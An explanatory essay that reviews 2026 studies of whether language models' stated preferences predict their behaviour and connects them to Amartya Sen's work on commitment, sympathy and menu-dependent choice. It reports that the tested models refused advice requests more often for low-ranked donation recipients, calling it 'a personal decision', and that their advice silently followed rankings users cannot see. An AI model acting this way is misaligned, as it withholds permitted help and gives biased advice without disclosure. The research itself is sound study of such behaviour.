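*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) covers several kinds of behaviour. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had five unnamed models from two companies compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs, then rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order.

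In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because answering "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both require comparing the same two recipients. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own rankings. The result still matters because chatbots often give advice, and a user who asks where to donate cannot tell that the answer follows a ranking the model already had.

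The refusals are stronger evidence. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about each pair, and all five models refused more often when the recipients ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). The models' explanations also varied with the ranking, which no one could have discovered from a single refusal. For three models, "this is a personal decision" made up 51% to 61% of refusals about the least-preferred quarter of recipients and 96% to 99% of those about the most-preferred quarter.

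In another experiment, closer to Zhou and Ackerman's, the models answered reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred.

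The researchers also tested the models as agents with web search and code tools, on general research questions and cybersecurity challenges. They found no effect of preference, but they used only ten recipients and ran each task five times per recipient, so they could have missed a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman's trouble with standard benchmarks suggests another reason for caution, since an agent that already does its best on such tasks cannot try harder for a recipient it prefers.

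Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences. If so, the preferences could still matter in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which produce consistent rankings but don't work as goals. The appeals for effort show that helpfulness training hadn't pushed writing quality to its limit, but the training could still stop preferences from affecting quality. Comparing versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training would be a better test.

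So far, models' rankings have predicted their behaviour best when the task involved judging the ranked items themselves, and poorly when the items were rewards for other work. An evaluator could reasonably use a model's ranking of charities to predict its advice about charities, but not how well it would translate a document to raise money for one of them.

### Inferring costs from decisions

An evaluator can infer an agent's preferences from the kind of decision it will have to make, instead of asking for them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. In one session, a model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred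 the decision.

Their method assigns a cost to a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), a false negative (missing an illness) and a deferral. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of heart disease, and the three costs are 1, 5 and 0.5. Diagnosing is wrong 80% of the time and ruling out is wrong 20% of the time, so the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost | Probability in the logit model |
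|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 31.6% |
| Rule out | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 25.8% |
| Defer | 0.5 | 42.6% |

Deferring has the lowest expected loss, but real decisions aren't perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore use a logit model, in which the probability of a decision with expected loss L is proportional to e^(−L). Here that gives deferring a probability of e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.8) + e^(−1) + e^(−0.5)), or 42.6%. They then choose values for the three losses that make the AI model's actual decisions as probable as possible.

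Multiplying every penalty by ten would raise the probability of deferring to about 95% without changing which decision has the lowest penalty. The overall size of the fitted penalties therefore reflects how reliably the model chooses the decision with the lowest penalty, while their ratios describe its trade-offs. In this example, a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues then counted how often each model made the decision with the lowest expected cost. They did the same with the costs the model gave when asked directly. In a further test, they put the model's own probability estimate into the prompt before it decided and fitted the costs again. The percentages of matching decisions were:

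| Model | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt | Costs the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 86.9 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 100.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 85.0 | 54.8 |

The fitted costs explain most decisions, but a high score doesn't always mean that a model weighs the costs. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which a deferral cost near zero explains perfectly. An evaluator should compare these scores with the score from always predicting the model's most common decision. The researchers also recorded a deferral when a model answered "No" to whether it could make a decision, but that answer might express uncertainty rather than a judgment that deferring costs less.

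The models' stated costs were a poor guide to their decisions, and usually exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient helped little. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to describe their own objectives. However, they asked the models what the costs "should be", and a doctor might sincerely say that missing heart disease should count twenty times as much as a false alarm without deciding that way in practice. The low scores show that evaluators can't use these stated costs to predict decisions, but are weaker evidence that the models can't describe how they decide.

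The researchers also told the models how bad one kind of error was relative to the other, then estimated this ratio again from the new decisions. The ratios usually moved towards the instructed values, but many stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than either. A developer who tells an agent that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm therefore still needs to check its decisions. All four models are now out of date, but the same check would work on newer ones.

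### Why the same action fits different preferences

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so Yamin and colleagues needed each model's probability estimates before they could infer how much weight it gives to each kind of error. The same choice can fit different weights, depending on the probability. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with an illness instead of ruling it out. If it puts the chance of illness at 20%, diagnosing has the lower expected loss only if a missed illness is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the chance at 60%, diagnosing has the lower expected loss even if a missed illness is only 0.7 times as bad.

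Social behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Abels and colleagues point out that an agent may cooperate because it cares about its partner, expects the partner to return the favour, or has misjudged how the partner will behave. Their models' one-off choices did not reliably predict play in the games, but preferences and errors fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. This suggests that evaluators should fit preferences to behaviour in situations similar to the ones they want to predict.

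Yamin and colleagues treat the probability a model reports as its belief. They found that adding random errors of about 10% to the reported probabilities changed the fitted ratios of how bad a missed illness is to how bad a false alarm is by no more than 2.5%. But a consistent difference between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on would not cancel out, as random errors partly do. If a model switches from ruling out an illness to diagnosing it when its reported probability reaches 20%, the fit implies that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model was acting on a probability of 40% in those cases, the true ratio is 1.5.

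One of their results suggests this could be a real problem. If a model already acts on its estimate, repeating that estimate in the prompt should change nothing. But the models became more decisive, as if deferring now had a bigger downside. Perhaps they hadn't been using the estimate, or perhaps seeing an explicit number changed how they weighed the downsides.

The researchers favour the second explanation, based on a similar test in which they supplied the correct probabilities and predicted how much this would improve each model's decisions. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements when the researchers assumed that each model's costs stayed the same, and 0.75 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions. The second set had an advantage, because its costs were fitted to the same decisions it was used to explain. Even so, the failure of the first set shows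 that an evaluator can't assume that new information will change only an agent's beliefs.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that an agent has accurate beliefs and suitable preferences but fails to turn them into the right action. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to estimate its beliefs from its internal activity and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves.

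The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, under the agent's estimated beliefs, between the best action and the action it takes. Suppose the agent's beliefs give an 80% chance that it is in a square where moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is in a square where these values are reversed. The expected value is 8 for moving left and 2 for moving right, so the gap is 6 if the agent moves right. If it moves left, the gap is zero even if it turns out to be in the other square, because the mistake came from its belief.

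Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act immediately to 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning didn't seem to narrow the gap by making the model represent its position more clearly. On positions that the probes hadn't seen in training, they identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

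The estimated values are the weak part of this evidence. Values inferred from moves made without reasoning correctly predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with 45.2% for values inferred from moves made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. Some of the larger gap without reasoning may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model valued, rather than from a failure to act on those values.

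If an agent consistently acted against its own preferences, evaluators who inferred its values from its actions would conclude that it preferred whatever those actions produced, and they would measure only a small belief-action gap. The gap can reveal occasional departures from an agent's usual choices, but it can't establish that those choices reflect the agent's preferences.

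## Sen's argument from sympathy and commitment

An evaluator who infers an agent's values from its actions assumes that the agent acts on those values. Economists often assume the same about people, and also that people choose whatever they expect to be best for themselves. In *Rational Fools* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 1977), Sen argued that people often choose for other reasons, and that a single ranking of outcomes is too simple to describe them.

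### One ranking with four jobs

The essay starts with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth thought this was close enough to true in war and trade, though not of people in general, and it let him give a clear answer to the old question of whether selfish behaviour could serve the general good. He also argued that people don't act for the good of everyone equally. Sen replies that selfishness isn't the only alternative, because people also act for their families, friends, communities and social classes.

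Economists can also make everyone self-interested by definition. If choice alone defines preference, as Samuelson proposed, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, including someone who gives everything away. Sen calls this "a robust piece of evasion". He grants that the theory isn't empty, since people could choose inconsistently, but points out that consistency is hard to test because people's tastes change and they like variety.

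Sen's main complaint in the essay is that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, express their view of what should be done, and describe what they choose.

Suppose a nurse has promised to cover a colleague's night shift but would enjoy staying at home much more. Staying at home is in her interest, and it would leave her better off even allowing for how she feels about the colleague. She goes because she thinks she ought to. A ranking that places going above staying describes her choice and her moral judgment, but not her interests or her welfare, which both favour staying. The "rational fool" of Sen's title is a person who has no use for the distinctions between choice, moral judgment, interests and welfare.

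To show how strange such a person would be, Sen imagines a stranger asking a man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, planning to open the envelope and check it for valuables. Both men are consistent, but people seldom treat each other like this, even when they could get away with it.

### Sympathy

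Sen describes two ways in which people depart from narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects your own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick. You show commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

Sen describes action based on sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, which can sound unfair to sympathetic people. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, separates the feeling from the action, which makes the claim easier to assess. A person can be glad that a friend has recovered from an illness without having done anything to help, and this gladness has no motive, selfish or otherwise. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if it helps someone else, benefits the person who does it, and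 would not have happened without the prospect of that benefit. Someone who sends money to flood victims in order to feel better, and would otherwise have kept it, meets all three conditions.

Sympathy of this kind is fairly easy to put into a utility function. Suppose the donor would feel 6 units better if the gift helped, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. The expected benefit is 3 units, so the donor gives if losing the money would lower their welfare by less than 3 units. The donor's welfare depends on other people, but the donor still chooses the act that gives them the higher expected welfare. The economist Gary Becker modelled altruism in this way, and Sen later accepted that an extended theory of self-interest could accommodate sympathy.

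### Commitment

Commitment is harder to accommodate. Sen first defines it as choosing an act that one believes will yield less personal welfare than another available act, so someone who ends up worse off through a miscalculation hasn't shown commitment.

In his best-known example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. Boy A invites boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A complains that this is unfair, B asks which apple A would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

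If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, B is right that A has no reason to complain, because B's pleasure in the large apple would make up for A's loss. A's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, even though it would have left him worse off. *Sen's Apples* treats the example as a case of following a social norm. A norm that whoever chooses should leave the better apple would explain both why A would have taken the small one and why he complained when B broke the norm. An observer who saw A take the small apple would have been wrong to conclude that he was better off with it.

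The first definition leaves out people who would have done the right thing even if it had made them worse off, but for whom it did not. For example, a shopkeeper may give honest change on principle in a town where honesty is also good for business. Sen therefore widens the definition to include acts that maximise the agent's expected welfare, as long as that is not the reason for them. The test is whether the agent would still have chosen the act if they had not expected it to maximise their welfare.

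Peacock notices a problem that remains under the wider definition. Suppose a woman expects 4 units of satisfaction from a donation and 6 from a restaurant meal, and she donates for the sake of the 4 units. This is an act of sympathy, because she donates to improve her own welfare. It also meets the first definition of commitment, because she passes up an act that would have been better for her. Yet Sen treats sympathy as egoistic and commitment as non-egoistic. Peacock solves this by defining commitment by the agent's reason. The donation is a commitment only if she would have acted on the same reason whatever effect she expected the donation to have on her welfare.

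This solution explains why commitment, unlike sympathy, breaks the link between choice and welfare. A committed agent may expect the chosen act to maximise their welfare, improve it a little, leave it unchanged, reduce it, or even minimise it. An observer can't tell from the choice alone which of these the agent expected.

### Three assumptions about self-interest

Sen's "Goals, Commitment, and Identity" (*Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, 1985) divided the assumption of self-interest into three parts and showed that a person can drop one without dropping the others.

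| Assumption | What it means | Someone who drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | My welfare depends only on what I have | A father who is miserable when his daughter is |
| Self-welfare goal | My only goal is my own welfare | A donor who wants a distant village to have clean water, and would want it even if it brought no satisfaction |
| Self-goal choice | I base each choice only on my own goals | A passenger who helps a neighbour do something the passenger considers pointless |

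Sympathy violates the first assumption, and commitment can violate either or both of the others. The donor still ranks outcomes and picks the best one, so a utility function can describe the donor's choices, but it should not be read as a measure of the donor's welfare.

An example in Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009) is more of a problem for utility maximisation. Someone is enjoying the sun in a window seat on a plane when the passenger in the next seat asks them to lower the shade so that he can see a computer game. The person by the window thinks the game is a waste of time and doesn't have the goal of helping people play it, but lowers the shade anyway. Sen thinks that people can let someone else's goals limit the pursuit of their own without adopting those goals. Peter and Schmid (2005) observe in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that this claim is more radical than the one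 in the 1977 essay, because it cuts the link between a person's choices and their goals, not only the link between their choices and their welfare.

### Two ways to cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, shows how these motives differ in practice. The table gives the agent's payoff first and its partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
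|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff defects, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If both players reason this way, they each get 1, when they could each have had 3.

Now suppose the agent adds its partner's payoff to its own, multiplied by a weight w. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 + 3w from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it cooperates when w is at least 2/3.

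If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates when w is at least 1/4. The agent needs less concern for its partner to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector.

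If the agent assigns probability p to its partner cooperating, the threshold is (1 + p) / (4 − p), which is about 0.43 at p = 0.5. The higher this probability, the more weight the agent must give its partner's payoff before it will cooperate.

A committed agent may cooperate without giving its partner's payoff any weight. Suppose the players have promised each other to cooperate, and the agent keeps promises as long as the other side does. The next table compares this agent with one that has made no promise but gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.8. The numbers in brackets are the second agent's values for cooperating and defecting.

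| Situation | Agent with a weight of 0.8 | Agent that keeps mutual promises |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | Cooperates (5.4, 5) | Cooperates |
| Defecting now pays 6 | Defects (5.4, 6) | Cooperates |
| Partner will get 3 whatever the agent does | Defects (5.4, 7.4) | Cooperates |
| Partner cancels the promise but still cooperates | Cooperates (5.4, 5) | Defects |
| Partner breaks the promise and defects | Cooperates (4, 1.8) | Defects |

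The agent that weighs payoffs and the agent that keeps promises both cooperate in the original game, so an observer who saw only that game couldn't tell them apart. The first should respond to changes in the payoffs, and the second to changes in what the players owe each other.

Raising the payoff for defecting is the least reliable of these changes. An agent with a weight of 2 would keep cooperating until that payoff exceeded 9, and a promise-keeper might give in if it were 500. Sen's definition does not require that a commitment hold against every possible payoff. Cancelling the promise is a better test because it leaves every payoff unchanged.

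The result also depends on which principle the agent follows. If it was committed to making sure the partner didn't lose out, it could reasonably defect once the partner was certain to get 3. Anyone using such a test needs to state the principle in advance, because almost any pattern of choices will fit some principle chosen afterwards.

The weight w doesn't distinguish the sympathetic father from the donor who wants clean water for its own sake, because the other person's payoff counts for something in both cases. One way to separate the two motives is to ensure that the agent will never learn what happened to its partner. An agent that helps for the pleasure of seeing the partner do well then has no reason to help, but one whose goal is the partner's welfare has as much reason as before.

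Sen pointed out in 1985 that unselfish goals don't remove the prisoner's dilemma by themselves. Suppose one player is raising money for schools and the other for hospitals, and the payoffs measure progress towards each player's cause. Neither wants anything for themselves, but each still does better by defecting. When both defect, each cause gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. If neither player cares about the other's cause, they need a reason to cooperate beyond pursuing their own goals.

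### Ranking the rankings

Sen proposed that a person can have more than one ranking of the same options. They might have one by their narrow interests, one by their welfare with sympathy included, one that describes what they actually choose, and one that reflects their moral views. They can then rank these rankings, and Sen calls the result a metaranking. Someone who enjoys eating meat but wishes they liked vegetarian food more would prefer to have a different ranking of meals from the one they choose by, and a single ranking of meals can't represent that preference.

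The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, which an agent can rank in 24 ways if it allows no ties. Three of these rankings matter most here. The selfish ranking puts defecting on a cooperator first and mutual cooperation second. Sen's assurance ranking swaps those two, so the agent wants to cooperate as long as its partner does. In an other-regarding ranking, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Sen suggested ordering these rankings morally, with the other-regarding one at the top, the assurance one next and the selfish one at the bottom. On this ordering, someone who can't manage unconditional cooperation would still do better, morally, to become a conditional cooperator than to stay selfish.

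In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (*Economica*, 1973), Sen considered two players who have the selfish ranking but act as if they had the assurance ranking, each expecting the other to do the same. They each get 3 instead of 1, so they do better even by the selfish ranking. An observer who fitted a utility function to their choices would find the assurance ranking and wrongly conclude that neither player would gain by exploiting the other.

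A metaranking describes such a person more fully, but it doesn't predict what they will do. The meat-eater who wishes they preferred vegetarian food may still order meat tonight. To predict the choice, an observer would also need to know when the person acts on the ranking they approve of. Economists have tried to make the idea more usable. Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, for instance, looks for versions of the revealed-preference axiom that connect choices with underlying preferences even when people don't consistently maximise utility.

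### Hausman's all-things-considered ranking

Peter and Schmid divide Sen's critique into three steps. Sen argues that commitment is an important part of human behaviour, that rational choice theory as most economists understand it can't accommodate commitment, and that we therefore need another theory of rational action. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Philip Pettit, who both replied to Sen in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2005, agree that commitment is important but think rational choice theory can accommodate it.

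Hausman's solution is to reserve the word "preference" for a person's ranking of the options with everything taken into account, including their interests, sympathies, habits and promises. The nurse's promise then helps determine her preference, so she prefers to work the shift and isn't choosing against her preferences, even though working makes her less comfortable.

The promise-keeping agent in the table shows how well this can work. No single weight on the partner's payoff explains its behaviour, because it cooperates with a cooperator, which requires a weight of at least 2/3, and defects on a defector, which requires a weight of at most 1/4. But a utility function that adds 4 to the agent's own payoff whenever it keeps a promise that is still in force reproduces all five of its choices. Cooperating is then worth 7 in the first three rows, more than the 5 or 6 it could get by defecting.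 When the partner cancels or breaks the promise, the agent no longer gets the extra 4 for cooperating, so it defects.

The 4 does not measure satisfaction. The agent may feel nothing about keeping its promise and be 2 units worse off for it. Hausman can agree, because preferences as he defines them aren't meant to measure welfare. His reply keeps the ranking but gives up using it to measure welfare, which is one of the things Sen said it couldn't do.

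The drawback is that the ranking depends on more than the payoffs, so an observer has to know about the promise. The same is true of the apples. Boy A would rather take the small apple than the large one, but would rather be left the large one than the small one. His ranking is consistent only if we count "taking the small apple" and "being left the small apple" as separate outcomes. Redescribing outcomes like this makes new choices harder to predict unless the observer also understands what produced the ranking. Hausman can fairly say that this is why he wants economists to study the factors behind preferences as well as the preferences.

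Sen could still object that calling everything a preference hides the difference between a nurse who goes to work for her colleague's sake and one who goes because she promised. Both have the same ranking tonight, but if the colleague finds another replacement and forgets to say so formally, only the nurse who promised has a reason to turn up. This is an objection to using the ranking alone, which Hausman doesn't recommend, and it doesn't show that either nurse lacks a ranking.

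### Acting on someone else's goal

Pettit accepts that commitments can change a person's goals, but he disagrees with Sen's more radical claim of 1985. He doubts that someone can act intentionally on a goal that isn't theirs. If the passenger lowers the shade so that the neighbour can see the screen, then letting the neighbour see it has become one of the passenger's goals, at least for the moment. The passenger may think the game is pointless and still have the goal of being polite.

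Part of the disagreement is about what a desire is. As Peter and Schmid report it, Pettit distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, a phenomenal desire is one that a person feels, like a craving for sunlight, while a non-phenomenal desire is whatever state directs their action towards a result, whether or not they feel anything. The passenger feels no desire to help with the game but lowers the shade on purpose, and for Pettit that is enough for a non-phenomenal desire.

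Sen answers that a rule can restrict how people pursue their goals without being another goal. A chess player who wants to win still doesn't move the opponent's pieces, but we wouldn't normally say the player is trading off winning against the goal of making legal moves.

A goal and a restriction can lead people to act differently. Someone whose goal is that people keep as many promises as possible would break one promise to make sure others keep two, but someone who treats promises as a restriction on their own conduct would refuse. An observer could tell the two apart by offering them that choice.

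A defender of Pettit can describe the second person as having the goal "that I don't break a promise now", which breaking the promise would defeat. Philosophers call such a goal agent-relative because it refers to the person who has it. *Sen's Apples* draws out the connection between commitment and agent relativity. With goals this specific, it is hard to think of an intentional act that Pettit's account couldn't cover. This makes his account hard to refute, but we can no longer use the claim that people always act on their own goals to predict what anyone will do. Sen's separate category of restrictions is more informative, since we can at least use it to predict that the person will refuse the trade.

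### Reasoning as a group

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives commitment a different basis. In "Unstrapping the Straitjacket of 'Preference'", published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2001, she argues that what it is rational for a person to do depends first on who they take themselves to be. Two players who see themselves as separate individuals each ask "What should I do?", and defect. If they see themselves as a pair, they can ask "What should we do?" They should cooperate, because that gives them 3 each instead of 1, so each player does their part.

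This differs from giving the partner's payoff a weight of 1, although both agents would cooperate with a cooperator. An agent with that weight would also cooperate with a known defector, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1. An agent that reasons as part of a pair has no reason to cooperate if the other player has made it clear that they are not acting as part of one.

The difference is even clearer when the players' interests don't conflict. Suppose two players each pick "high" or "low". They get 2 each if they both pick high, 1 each if they both pick low, and nothing if they pick differently. A player who expects the other to pick low should also pick low, whatever weight w they give the other's payoff, because low is then worth 1 + w to them and high is worth 0. So concern for each other doesn't tell them which to pick. If they ask which combination is best for the two of them, the answer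 is obviously that both pick high.

Joint reasoning can therefore explain choices that no amount of sympathy can. It doesn't explain when people reason as a group, or which group they reason as. The nurse belongs to a family that wants her at home and a team that needs her at work. On Anderson's account, she should settle who she is before she decides what to do, but she may find that harder than deciding whether to go to work. An outside observer's prediction of her choice is only as good as the evidence about which group she identifies with.

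Hans Bernhard Schmid uses a similar idea to defend Sen against Pettit. According to Peter and Schmid, he accepts all three steps of Sen's critique and argues that the claim about goals makes sense when the goals are collective. A violinist in an orchestra plays a quiet accompaniment because the orchestra is performing a symphony, which no player could perform, or sensibly intend to perform, alone. Pettit could reply that the violinist has the individual goal of playing their part. The violinist does have this goal, but only because of what the orchestra is doing, so an explanation that left out the orchestra's goal would be incomplete.

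### What a choice can reveal about welfare

Nobody in this debate claims that if a person chose something, it must have been better for her. Hausman and Pettit reject that inference as firmly as Sen does, and the nurse's case is enough to refute it as a general rule. Someone could still defend it by saying that she must have expected to feel guilty at home, so going to work was better for her because it spared her the guilt. This is sometimes true, but anyone who insists on it in every case, whatever people report and however much they give up, is returning to the definition of self-interest that Sen called an evasion.

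The refutation applies to AI agents too. If a model reliably chooses one outcome over another, that alone doesn't show that the chosen outcome is better for the model, even if things can go well or badly for it. The model could be following a rule that its developers trained into it.

Sen's examples from 1977 don't settle whether one ordering can represent a committed agent's choices. In the nurse, apple and promise-keeper examples, the agent has a consistent ranking once the outcomes include promises and the manner of choosing. The remaining disagreement is over how much detail an outcome can contain before the ranking stops being useful. For the promise-keeper, a short description is enough, because one added number covers all five situations. An agent with dozens of commitments that apply in different circumstances might need a separate entry for nearly every choice, and a list of its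 commitments would then predict its behaviour better than a ranking.

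## Choices that depend on what else is on offer

An agent with commitments may change its choice between two options when a third becomes available, even if it never chooses the third. Economists call this menu dependence. It is a problem for evaluators who fit rankings to pairwise comparisons, as Mazeika and colleagues do, because such an agent can answer every pairwise question consistently and still pick an option the ranking doesn't predict from a list of three.

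### Two conditions on choice

A choice function takes any menu of options and returns the one the agent would choose, or several if the agent would be equally willing to take any of them. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) applies choice functions to language models that make suggestions or decisions for a user.

Sen uses two conditions to check whether a choice function fits a ranking. Under condition α, an agent that chooses an option from a large menu must also choose it from any smaller part of that menu that includes it. In Sen's example, a world champion from Pakistan must also be a champion of Pakistan. Under condition β, if the agent is willing to choose either of two options from a menu, then after more options are added it must be willing to choose both or neither of the two. If two players share the championship of Pakistan and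 one of them is a world champion, the other must be too.

In "Choice Functions and Revealed Preference" (*Review of Economic Studies*, 1971), Sen proved that an agent's choice function satisfies α and β if and only if the agent always chooses whatever comes highest in some complete and transitive ranking. The result requires the choice function to cover every menu of two or three options.

An evaluator who asks only about pairs can look for cycles but can't test α. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking fits these choices, but they satisfy both conditions because none of the menus contains another. If we offer all three options together, the agent has to violate α whatever it picks. If it picks A, for example, α requires it to pick A over C, but it picks C.

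An agent with gaps in its ranking can satisfy α and violate β. The owner of the Fabergé egg would accept either the wedding album or the egg minus a dollar. Once the egg itself is also on offer, the album is still acceptable but the egg minus a dollar is not. A violation of β can therefore indicate incomplete preferences rather than confusion. Forcing the agent to pick a single option hides the violation, so an evaluator could instead ask for every option the agent would accept.

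### Good reasons to violate α

Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes several people who violate α for good reasons. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. Another guest wants as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice. This guest chooses the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but the medium slice when a large one is also offered.

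In the third case, a visitor to a distant acquaintance's home can stay for tea or leave, and stays. If the acquaintance offers cocaine as well as tea, the visitor leaves.

All three people pick x from a menu of x and y but pick y when z is added, though for different reasons. The dinner guests follow rules of conduct, and a larger menu changes which options those rules permit. In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (*Econometrica*, 1997), Sen describes such a person as first excluding the options they consider impermissible, then taking the best of what is left. The second guest always prefers more cake, but the rule excludes a different slice from each menu.

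The visitor leaves because of what they learn about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, not because they have a rule against tea. They might leave just as quickly if a neighbour had told them the same thing.

The 1997 paper adds cases in which it matters who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but wouldn't rush to take it. The guest would end up in the same chair either way, so a ranking of where people sit can't explain the difference. Questionnaires about outcomes have the same limitation. A model may rank one state of the world above another in its answers but still refuse to bring the higher-ranked state about itself.

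Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another are not statements, so they cannot contradict each other in the way statements can. They conflict only if we assume something about what the guest was trying to do.

The guest still has a ranking. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, quotes Sen's remark that for each menu there is "a clear and cogent ordering" behind the decision. The ordering changes with the menu, so a person can reverse their choice between two menus without having changed their mind about anything.

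### Describing outcomes more finely

A defender of the single ranking can describe the outcomes in more detail, as with the two boys' apples. "Taking the last apple" then differs from "taking one of two apples", so the guest never reversed a choice. Sen accepts that people can rank outcomes described this way. Osmani explains that Sen calls the result alone a "culmination outcome", and the result together with the process that produced it a "comprehensive outcome".

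We can make useful predictions from the fuller description. Suppose we give the three slices of cake values of 1, 2 and 3 for size, then subtract 10 from whichever is the largest on offer. With only the small and medium slices, the values are 1 and −8, so the guest takes the small one. With all three, the values are 1, 2 and −7, so the guest takes the medium one. The same function predicts that the guest will take the second-largest slice from any new plate.

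If we may add any detail we like to the description of an outcome, we can make any behaviour consistent. To limit this, Broome proposes in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning the mountains down would be cowardly. Maurice can claim that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Broome holds that this removes the inconsistency only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is plausibly rational to care about cowardice.

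By the same standard, taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several, because it leaves none for anyone else. But buying a camera is the same outcome whether or not a worse camera is also on offer, because the buyer takes home the same camera at the same price.

Broome's limit depends on a judgment about which preferences are rational, and that judgment can't be inferred from the choices alone. This puts him closer to Sen than the dispute over redescription suggests, because both rely on a standard from outside the choices. Broome keeps the consistency conditions and uses the standard to decide what counts as an outcome, while Sen uses it to decide whether violating the conditions is a fault at all. An evaluator of an AI agent could take this standard from the rules the agent's developer or user has given it, as long as the evaluator writes those rules down before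 seeing the agent's choices.

### Decoys

People's choices can also depend on the other options for bad reasons. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) borrows a design from marketing research in which Brands 1 and 2 are comparable. The researchers then add a decoy, Brand 3, which is worse than Brand 2 but not worse than Brand 1. People show the attraction effect if the decoy makes them more likely to choose Brand 2.

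Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) found the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the models acted as recruiters. Adding an inferior candidate as a decoy made the models more likely to choose the candidate who was clearly better than the decoy, even when the prompt warned them about decoys. The decoy's gender strengthened the effect, although it was irrelevant to the decision. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found the attraction effect in several GPT models, along with others such as the compromise effect, in which an option is more likely to be chosen when it is in the middle.

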